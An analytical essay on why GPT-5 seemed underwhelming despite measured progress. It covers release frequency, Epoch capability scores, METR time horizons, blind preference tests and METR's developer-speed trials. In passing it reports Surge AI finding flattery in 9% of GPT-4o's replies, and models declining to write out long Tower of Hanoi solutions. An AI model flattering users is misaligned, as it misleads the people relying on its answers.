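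OpenAI struggled to produce a model that deserved the name GPT-5. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeats a rumour that the company considered giving that name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but decided that each fell short. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4, and Sam Altman introduced it in February 2025 as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". According to Understanding AI, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, should have been called GPT-5 because it was a dramatic improvement on earlier models.

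OpenAI eventually used the name GPT-5 for a redesigned product. Altman had announced in February that it would combine several of the company's technologies, including o3, so that users no longer had to choose a model from a menu. That announcement gave readers little reason to expect a breakthrough. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* also cited a report that the step up from GPT-4 would be much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

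Altman raised expectations for GPT-5 when he promoted it. According to CTech, he said that talking to GPT-4 had felt like talking to a student, and that GPT-5 would feel like talking to an expert with a doctorate.

### A faulty start

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the GPT-5 launch messy in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. OpenAI presented mislabelled charts, its live demonstrations had bugs, and it withdrew its older models without warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the model.

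GPT-5 was also several models under one name. Software called a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and at first it worked poorly. Willison (2025) quotes business professor Ethan Mollick's complaint that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst. On one composite benchmark, GPT-5 ranked first at a high reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest setting. Two people trying GPT-5 at the same time could therefore get opposite impressions of how good it was.

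Soon after GPT-5's release, *New Scientist* wrote that the model's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down. An article by Newport in *The New Yorker* asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked "Is AI hitting a wall?" Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, saw a plateau, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. That article's writer had at first called GPT-5 "surprisingly incremental", but later decided he had been too hasty.

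### Mowshowitz's reasons for underestimation

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares this reception with that of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He thinks people overrated R1 and underrated GPT-5, for similar reasons working in opposite directions. His list for GPT-5 runs roughly as follows:

- People assumed that OpenAI had used, and paid for, far more computing power than it had.
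- Users' first experience was poor, with usage limits, missing models and a broken router.
- The model's style was new, and many people judged the fast version when they should have judged the reasoning version.
- GPT-5 came out directly after a release from Anthropic, and earlier models had already delivered the most impressive gains. People then left those gains out when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.
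- OpenAI had designed the model for efficiency, and critics didn't take that into account.
- A story about hype and lost momentum spread, with help from people who already thought OpenAI was failing.
- The name raised expectations.

Only the point about earlier models concerns how often companies release them. The others are specific to this launch, and any of them could have disappointed people even if OpenAI had released nothing since GPT-4. People might have received GPT-5 quite differently if the launch had gone smoothly and the model had had a more modest name. Its reception is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of small releases than it first appears.

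### What should GPT-5 be compared with?

Lambert argued most directly that benchmark progress had felt slower for a while because frequent releases made each step smaller, though many small steps still add up to a large change. But he thought the disappointment was partly justified. He expected benchmark gains to come a bit more slowly from then on, and thought GPT-5 had made it harder to argue for an explosive takeoff in ability.

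The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar case in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. When GPT-4 came out, people compared it with much older technology, since the original ChatGPT was built on a model line already nearly a year behind, whereas they compared GPT-5 with rival models released in the previous few months.

Lovely asked the *New Scientist* writer which benchmarks showed a smaller leap for GPT-5, and the writer named two. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

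Saturation limits both comparisons. After GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, later models could gain at most 14 points, so none could repeat the earlier 42-point gain. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems that GPT-3 had failed, and GPT-5 solved the equivalent of 80% of those that remained, so the later gain was larger as a share of the problems left to solve.

Harder tests show bigger gains. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI later found faults in the benchmark that make the exact figure doubtful, but they can hardly account for a 62-point gain. However, Lovely chose benchmarks that favoured his argument, just as the *New Scientist* article had.

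### Epoch's comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

Epoch AI tried to make the comparison more systematic. It looked for benchmarks that the AI community often cited at the time and on which the earlier model had struggled, then measured how many percentage points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3 and GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 made large gains on the benchmarks of their day.

Epoch calls the approach naive because it treats a rise from 90% to 95% the same as a rise from 50% to 55%, although the first is arguably harder and more significant. Epoch also had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three benchmarks, so it used scores from later versions, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

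The choice of benchmarks creates a bigger problem. When an old model did poorly on a test, the new one has plenty of room to improve, and people tend to cite a test when models start to make progress on it. Epoch would probably have found impressive gains on such tests even if progress had slowed somewhat. Its results are good evidence against a halt, but they can't show whether the pace changed.

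The time horizon is better suited to that question because METR used the same measure for all three models. According to Epoch, GPT-4's 50% time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Lovely gives the underlying estimates as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

GPT-5's leap was smaller than GPT-4's, but it also took less time, so the pace hardly changed. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and its 36-fold increase amounts to 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and its 25-fold increase amounts to 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months.

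Later measurements make GPT-5 look better. On the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4's time horizon is 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's is 214 minutes, about a 61-fold increase, or one doubling every 4.9 months. But METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and left out GPT-3, so there is no new figure for the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The old figure, a 36-fold increase, is not directly comparable because it came from a smaller set of tasks.

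### How release frequency shrinks each step

Lambert's argument can be written as a formula:

average step = yearly rate of progress ÷ number of releases per year

Suppose frontier models gain 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and companies release three record-setting models a year. The average step is 2.7 points. If progress speeds up to 15 points a year but companies release 12 such models, the average step falls to 1.25 points. Each new model looks less than half as impressive as before, although annual progress has nearly doubled.

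Suppose an observer notices only steps of more than two points. In the slower period, she notices every release and counts all 8 points. In the faster period, if the steps are equal in size, she notices none of the 12 releases and concludes that progress has stopped.

The number of releases rose sharply. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, another 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. o1 kept it the longest of these, for 98 days.

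The following table lists the models that raised the record between GPT-4 (ECI 125.8) and GPT-5, counting models released on the same day separately.

| Model | Released | ECI | Step above previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
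| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 5.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.5 | 1.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 0.6 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5 scored 24.2 points above GPT-4 but only 2.0 above the previous record. The median of the 12 steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.2 points. An observer who noticed only steps of more than two points would have seen the gains from o1-preview, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before rounding, those three gains add up to 14.2 of the 24.2 points, so the observer would have missed about 40% of the progress, including the gain from GPT-5.

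The exact share of progress she misses depends on small choices. If she treated models released on the same day as one step, she would notice 17.1 points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a separate page, puts OpenAI's June 2025 model at 147, which would make GPT-5's step about three points. With both changes, she would notice about 20 points and miss only a sixth of the progress.

The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch counts any increase as a new record even when the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The ECI didn't exist when these models came out, so people couldn't have been reacting to its scores.

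The explanation also doesn't fit the reports in November 2024 that AI had hit a scaling wall. Small steps can't have caused those reports, because they appeared between the two largest steps, to o1-preview and o1, which together account for half of the total gain.

### When does the reference point move?

The formula shows that steps get smaller, but whether people lose track of the total depends on what they compare each new model with.

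An observer who compares each new model with GPT-4 until one is clearly better will not notice an improvement in Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo. She will notice one in GPT-4o, which is three points above GPT-4, and will then compare later models with GPT-4o. If she continues this way through the table, she counts all 24.2 points, though she notices some of the improvement late.

The observer who counted 14.2 points also had a threshold of two points, but her reference point moved with every release, even when she had noticed no improvement. People miss progress made in small steps only if they keep updating their idea of normal without noticing the change. Lovely says people do seem to compare new releases with the best available alternative, but his evidence is GPT-5's reception, which is what the explanation is supposed to account for.

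Launches probably encourage people to compare new models only with other recent ones. A company usually presents a new model beside its current rivals because customers are choosing among them and don't need to know GPT-4's score. But commentators make a mistake when they use the same chart to judge how fast AI is improving, because it leaves out older models.

Peter Gostev, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted to compare a June 2023 version of GPT-4 side by side with a newer model, but had trouble finding an interesting task that the older one could do. The GPT-4 version wouldn't draw a pelican on a bicycle, and none of the code it wrote for him worked. He agreed that GPT-5 was a fairly small advance on o3 but thought it absurd to say there had been no progress in two years.

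A written forecast can also serve as a fixed reference point. Before GPT-5's release, Wildeford predicted that METR would measure the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's original estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, somewhat below his central guess but well inside the range. He called the model "very on-trend" and didn't change his estimate of when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

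### What psychologists have found about gradual change

Psychologists have studied each part of this explanation, though mostly with money, numbers and weather. In *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than by the final amount alone. That fits the reception of GPT-5, which was a large gain compared with GPT-4 but a disappointment compared with Altman's promises.

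Research on weather shows that people's reference points shift. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that Americans posted less about unusual temperatures after a few years of similar ones. Their idea of normal weather seemed to depend mainly on the temperatures they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

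The climate research supports the idea that people can get used to a change without noticing how far it has gone, but its timescale doesn't fit AI well. If people updated their idea of a normal chatbot as slowly as their idea of normal weather, they would have compared GPT-5 with models from 2023 or earlier and found it astonishing. The explanation works only if people's point of comparison shifts within weeks or months. That could happen because companies advertise new models, but the climate research doesn't show it.

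In a second climate study, *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (2025), Grace Liu and colleagues showed some participants a chart of gradually rising winter temperatures and others a chart of whether a lake had frozen each year. The trends were equivalent, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change was having a greater impact. The researchers suggest that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift.

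Some AI progress crosses a threshold, as when GPT-3, which could barely follow instructions, gave way to models that could. Other progress is gradual, such as a coding score that rises by a few points with each model. Lovely suggests that as models improve, fewer thresholds remain for ordinary users to notice. If so, later progress would seem slower even if capability improved at a constant rate, however often companies released models.

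People also underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. Their guesses were far too low, and it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. Wagenaar and Han Timmers (1978) found that people did no better when they saw more data points, so frequent releases by themselves may not help people forecast AI.

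These experiments tested how people predict what comes next. They don't show that people misjudge improvements they have already seen, so they can't explain why GPT-5 disappointed some people. The results apply to measures that grow exponentially, such as the time horizon, but not to the ECI.

None of these studies tested how people perceive AI. When Morris criticises the normal-technology view on the grounds that people struggle with exponential growth, she is applying research on other topics to AI.

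As a rough check, someone who ignored exponential growth entirely could start from the public's LEAP forecast for 2026 and add 1.5 hours every eight months. They would then expect the 80% time horizon to reach 8 hours in early 2029. The public's median answer was 2037, so something other than ignoring exponential growth must also have influenced it, such as an expectation that progress would stall or distrust of the measure.

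### Had progress really slowed?

Smaller steps can also reflect a real slowdown. In the formula, the average step shrinks when releases become more frequent, but it also shrinks when the yearly rate of progress falls.

Newport gives the most developed argument that the pace of progress had fallen. He says that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because they were pretrained on a larger scale. When that became less effective, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares this to tuning up a car instead of building a better one. He thinks it raised scores on specific benchmarks without the large practical gains of earlier years. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

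The computer scientist David Bader also thought improvements were slowing. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published the day GPT-5 launched, he said they were no longer as dramatic as in the first couple of releases. But smaller improvements in each release may not mean slower progress overall, because companies had begun to release models much more often.

One reply to Newport is that GPT-5 was not a real test of scaling up pretraining. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI used almost 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-3, but only about three times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. The last figure is speculative. If it is roughly right, people who compared the two leaps were comparing a large increase in computing power with a small one.

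That reply doesn't fully address Newport's argument, because OpenAI had already tried a much bigger model. GPT-4.5 took about 18 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, but its ECI is 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, which came out earlier. OpenAI may have kept GPT-5 small because the larger model had improved too little for the computing power it used. Newport was therefore probably right that pretraining was producing smaller gains, though not that progress as a whole had nearly stopped.

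Observers can separate the pace of progress from the number of releases by comparing only the best models available at fixed dates. Epoch's table allows this comparison for periods of about a year.

| Period | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | o3 | 19.5 |
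| April 2025 to April 2026 | o3 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.2 |

The year before GPT-5's release had the fastest progress of the three. The gain was somewhat smaller the next year, which includes GPT-5, though the scores are uncertain enough that the two rates could be the same. A sceptic could reasonably say in August 2025 that progress had slowed after o1 and o3, but the fixed-date comparison does not support the stronger claim that it had nearly stopped.

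The first row is the most surprising. Lovely recalls that in 2023 leading researchers began to warn of existential risk and an open letter called for a six-month pause, partly because AI seemed to be moving faster than almost anyone had expected. Concern about the pace was high while the measured frontier barely moved, and "hitting a wall" headlines appeared after it had risen by 20 points in a year. This is the best evidence that people respond more to single large steps than to the underlying rate. But it is only one history, and much else differed between 2023 and 2025. For example, many people in 2023 were trying a chatbot for the first time.

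Some well-informed people had good reason to be disappointed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a scenario of very fast progress in which models would already have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours, but they had not. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress was somewhat faster but had not jumped dramatically. Wildeford likewise thought GPT-5 was evidence against extremely rapid improvement in reasoning models. Redwood and Wildeford both lowered their estimates of an extreme outcome, but neither concluded that AI was slowing down.

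### Can constant launches make progress seem faster?

Frequent releases could also make progress seem faster. If launches rose from three a year to twelve, an observer who judged progress by the number of launches would think it had quadrupled, even though progress in the earlier example had not quite doubled. Every release brings announcements and press coverage, whether the improvement is large or trivial.

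Research on how people value gains gives some support to the idea that several small releases can seem more impressive than one large one. Kahneman and Tversky held that each extra unit of gain matters less to people than the one before, so two small gains can feel better than one gain of the same total size. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), the economist Richard Thaler asked people who would be happier, a man who won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another or a man who won $75 in one. Most chose the man with two prizes. If people judged AI releases the same way, splitting GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 into a dozen launches would have made it seem more impressive.

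Unlike a lottery win, however, a small improvement in a chatbot may go unnoticed. Splitting a gain could therefore make it feel bigger if people notice each part, but smaller if the parts are too small to notice. Both effects could occur in one person, who might be tired of hearing about new models and unable to tell the latest two apart.

Quinnipiac University's polling of American adults gives little support to the idea that frequent small releases generally lead people to miss progress. If they did, many adults should have said that AI was developing more slowly than they had expected, but very few did. The people who complained that GPT-5 was a letdown were mainly those who follow AI closely, and Lambert expected almost all ordinary users to be happy with the upgrade. But the poll doesn't show that releases made people overestimate the pace either, since those surprised by how fast AI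 was developing may have been right to be.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An experiment could isolate the effect of release frequency. Researchers would collect answers to the same set of tasks from GPT-4, GPT-5 and the models in between, and remove the models' names. One group of participants would see every model's answers in order of release, and another would see only those from GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both groups would then say how much better the last model's answers were than the first's.

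The group that saw every model should report less improvement than the other group if small steps hide progress, and more if repeated launches exaggerate it. Similar answers from both groups would suggest that the number of releases matters little, and that GPT-5's reception depended more on its name, its faulty launch or Altman's promises. The researchers could also test for those by telling some participants that the last model was called GPT-5 and others that it was a minor update.

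The study would have to account for when people's reference points move. A participant who sees twelve models in an hour can easily remember the first, but someone who lived through those releases had more than two years to forget it. A better version would run for months. At intervals, it would ask participants to rate progress since the start, then show them the original answers again and ask for a second rating. If the second rating was much higher, they had forgotten how much had changed.

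Participants might be right that the latest models are not much better. To test for a real slowdown, researchers could ask specialists every year to compare the best current model with the best one from twelve months earlier, without telling them which is which. If the specialists preferred the newer model less and less often, that would be evidence that useful progress had slowed, regardless of how many models had come out in between.

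The choice of judges and tasks would matter a lot. On LMArena, a website where members of the public vote between anonymous answers, GPT-5 was only slightly ahead of a Google model. Wildeford thinks typical voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one, because both handle everyday questions well enough. A panel that set only everyday questions would report a slowdown even if models were improving quickly at harder work.

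## Why some observers see the gains and others do not

Two people can follow AI equally closely and disagree about its progress because they have seen different things. A mathematician who gives a paid model research problems will form a different impression from a student who asks a free chatbot for help with an essay, even if neither is biased. People also encounter different failures and differ in how well they can judge an answer. Long experience doesn't always help. METR timed experienced software developers who were sure that AI was making them faster, and found that it had slowed them down.

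### Progress that most users never test

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that AI progress had continued but moved to places where few people look. One example was a set of doctoral-level science questions. In June 2023, the best model scored barely better than chance on the hardest of them. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human specialists, and o3 improved on its scores three months later. People who use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals would have had no reason to notice these gains.

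He also cited a METR test that gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning problems. The agents did better when both had two hours. The median expert did better with more time, but the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts at eight hours. That result is easier to interpret than a benchmark score because it compares the agents with people who do this work for a living.

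In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely says he was wrong when he wrote in June 2024 that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4. He calls progress "increasingly illegible". Ordinary users still used chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", and people outside the industry had no easy way to tell what a higher programming score meant. Many large news sites didn't mention o3 when OpenAI announced it. The journalist Kelsey Piper makes a similar point about casual observers in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (2025), according to its abstract.

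Lovely cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT as evidence that AI was already speeding up science. The paper reported that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI. MIT later reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discourse, and TIME removed the reference from Lovely's essay. His suggestion that the hidden gains were already changing science relied on that paper, but the test results do not depend on it.

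The argument can also be used to dismiss ordinary users who see no improvement, leaving them to take specialists' word that AI has improved. In Quinnipiac's poll, graduates were hardly more likely than other people to say AI was developing faster than they had expected, so there is little sign that education affects who sees the gains. But a degree is only a rough proxy for having tested AI on expert work, which many graduates never do.

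### Different products under one name

People who say they have tried ChatGPT may have used very different systems. In April 2026, Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which suggested a GPT-4o-era model. Voice mode was much weaker than the other models, though he thought users would naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

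Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, about a growing gap in how people understand AI. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while its best paid coding agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Both observations were accurate, and a person who had seen only one of these products would have a poor idea of what the other was like.

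Impressions of AI also go out of date. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy's advice that people who knew AI as something like ChatGPT had to look again as of December 2025, when agents began to complete long jobs reliably. For someone who tried a chatbot in spring 2025 and gave up on it, that experience would tell them little about an agent released the following winter.

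When GPT-5 launched, a faulty router gave different models even to people who opened the same product on the same day. Altman said the router had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Willison (2025). He promised to show users more clearly which model was answering. Some people who get the stronger setting dislike it. In an informal Gartner poll of 53 people, one security executive rated ChatGPT-5 on its default "Thinking" setting worse than earlier versions, because it took about a minute to reply and the answers were no better.

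According to Altman, 7% of ChatGPT's Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of its free users picked a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5, so on most days nearly all free users were judging AI by weaker models. The median OpenAI researcher, by contrast, now uses thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day.

In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that those who used AI more, or who used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex, said it added more value to their work. But people who benefit more from a tool will also use it more, so the survey can't show that using AI more changed their minds. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and those with strong views may have been the most willing to respond. A better test would be to ask a random sample of the public which AI products they use and how fast they think AI is improving.

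### Jagged capability

AI models do very well on some tasks and fail on others that people find easy, a pattern called jagged capability. In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy says this happens because training works better on tasks a computer can check and because developers put most of their effort into work that businesses will pay for. The gains therefore cluster in programming and similar fields, while a person who wants advice or conversation may see little change.

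*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post, draws on tasks where models are weak. It argues that progress is slow and incremental, partly because language models make major errors in everyday use, such as failing to understand that an event in 2025 couldn't have caused an event in 2024. A programmer whose agent has just repaired a large project has seen a model do well. Both experiences are real, but it would be wrong to assume from either one that the model is as good, or as bad, at everything else.

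People can also disagree about what a failure means. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested models' reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says the models failed because they refused to write out hundreds of moves, though they could easily write a program to do it. He thinks they lacked persistence rather than intelligence. If he is right, better training could fix the problem quickly, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the models couldn't reason.

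How much AI helps also depends on the user's own skill. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped all of them equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the ideas, those whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts in it. Two colleagues could therefore use the same model on the same project and reach different conclusions about how useful it was.

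Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Suppose an old model succeeds on 70% of a user's tasks and a new one succeeds on 85%, so it fails half as often. If the user tries each model on ten tasks, there is a 29% chance that the new one will do no better than the old one. Most people try far fewer than ten comparable tasks before they form an opinion.

### Can people tell which model is better?

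Goedecke also thinks people are bad at judging intelligence close to or above their own. You can easily tell that a system is weaker than you because you can see its mistakes. When it is stronger, you are the one making the mistakes, so you have to rely on subtler clues, such as whether you often come to agree with it later. He thinks this is why the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 seemed so large and later advances seem ambiguous.

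An earlier essay, Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall?*, also said that people were "hitting against our ability to evaluate these models", but it attributed this mainly to saturated tests and gave examples of fields, such as law, where o1 was clearly better than its predecessor. Goedecke's argument is about the person judging, so a harder test would help only if somebody could mark it.

Goedecke's argument weakens the common inference that AI progress has slowed because people haven't noticed a large improvement. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, one commenter made this inference, writing that a large jump from the original GPT-4 would have been obvious. If Goedecke is right, the commenter might have missed a real jump. But his argument doesn't show that one occurred, and he says that growth in raw intelligence may have slowed.

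People can judge work beyond their own ability more easily when it has a clear outcome. A weak chess player can see which of two grandmasters wins, even if he can't tell from their moves who is better, and a manager who can't read code can see whether the program works. Quality is hardest to judge in advice, essays and conversation, which make up much of what ordinary users ask for.

Several companies and researchers have compared people's reactions to older and newer models:

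- OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports how often the company's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on three kinds of question.
- Karpathy ran a public poll in February 2025 on answers to five humorous prompts, which TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) summarises.
- Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as life advice, without knowing which model was which.
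- Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* asked annotators to write prompts that would reveal differences between GPT-5's reasoning version and other models.
- *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had annotators score replies in a conversation.

| Comparison | Older model | Newer model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Testers preferred the newer model on 57–63% of questions |
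| Karpathy's poll | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | Voters preferred the older model on four of five prompts |
| Surge AI | GPT-4o | GPT-5, chat version | 48% preferred the older model, 43% the newer |
| Scale AI | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, reasoning version | The newer model won 31% of comparisons, leaving out ties |
| *Evaluating Language Models* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Annotators tended to prefer the older model |

The only clear result in favor of a newer model comes from the company that was selling it. Surge AI calls its result a clear preference for GPT-4o, but if people had no preference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in eight. A public website offering a similar blind test also produced split results, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*.

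The judges in Scale AI's comparison picked the older model too consistently for chance, which suggests they could tell the models apart. Judges who saw no difference would have split about evenly. Ordinary users of Scale's chat service also ranked GPT-5 lower the more reasoning it did. But they ranked its chat version joint first, well ahead of GPT-4.1, so they could recognise a newer model that was better at conversation.

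People in these tests seem to judge how pleasant an answer is to read as much as how good it is. An examination of 60 replies in the GPT-3.5 comparison found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. Surge AI's evaluators found problems with flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and only 2% of GPT-5's, but some of them liked GPT-4o's warmth. A developer can improve a model in ways that make some users like it less.

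LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of 139 models, found that experts' harder prompts separated the leading models better than general prompts did. That supports Goedecke, but it also supports Lovely, because expert prompts test the fields where models have improved most. Karpathy explained his poll similarly. According to TBPN Digest, he preferred GPT-4.5 on all five prompts and attributed the difference to "high taste". He may have been right, but if he knew which answers came from the newer model, that could also have influenced him.

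### Developers who felt faster and worked more slowly

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR that tested whether daily use of a tool is a good guide to whether it helps. The 16 programmers in the trial worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve, and had an average of five years' experience on them.

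Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

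Without random assignment, developers might have used AI only for the jobs that suited it, which would have made it look better than it was. Listing the jobs in advance also kept developers from appearing more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The next table applies that result and people's estimates to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

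| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

Weeks of experience moved the developers' estimate by only four points, leaving it 39 points from the measured result. They were better at predicting which jobs would be long, and their forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is perfect). Whether AI shortens a job is harder to learn, because a developer does each job only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken.

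Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker, though the researchers found no clear evidence that developers had chosen to work more slowly because it was easier.

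The setting was unusually hard for AI to help with, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite result at Google, where 96 engineers finished a complex task in about 21% less time with the company's AI tools, although the margin of error was wide. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise from the slowdown they found or to assume that it would last. The models they tested are now long out of date, but the gap between the developers' impressions and their measured speed is still relevant to anyone who judges AI by feel.

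### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR called the data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to work without AI. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Among participants, 30–50% said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

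A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers keep the tasks best suited to AI out of it. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on one task in five and 5% on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 16%, but researchers will measure only 5% if developers leave out the tasks with the 60% saving.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the missing developers and jobs. It found a speed-up of 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, compared with 6% across the whole sample, but didn't present the 20% figure as a best guess.

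The blog post *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) emphasizes that developers turned down paid work because they couldn't use AI. These developers clearly valued the tools, but their refusals can't show how much time AI saves, because developers in the first trial also had confidence in tools that were slowing them down.

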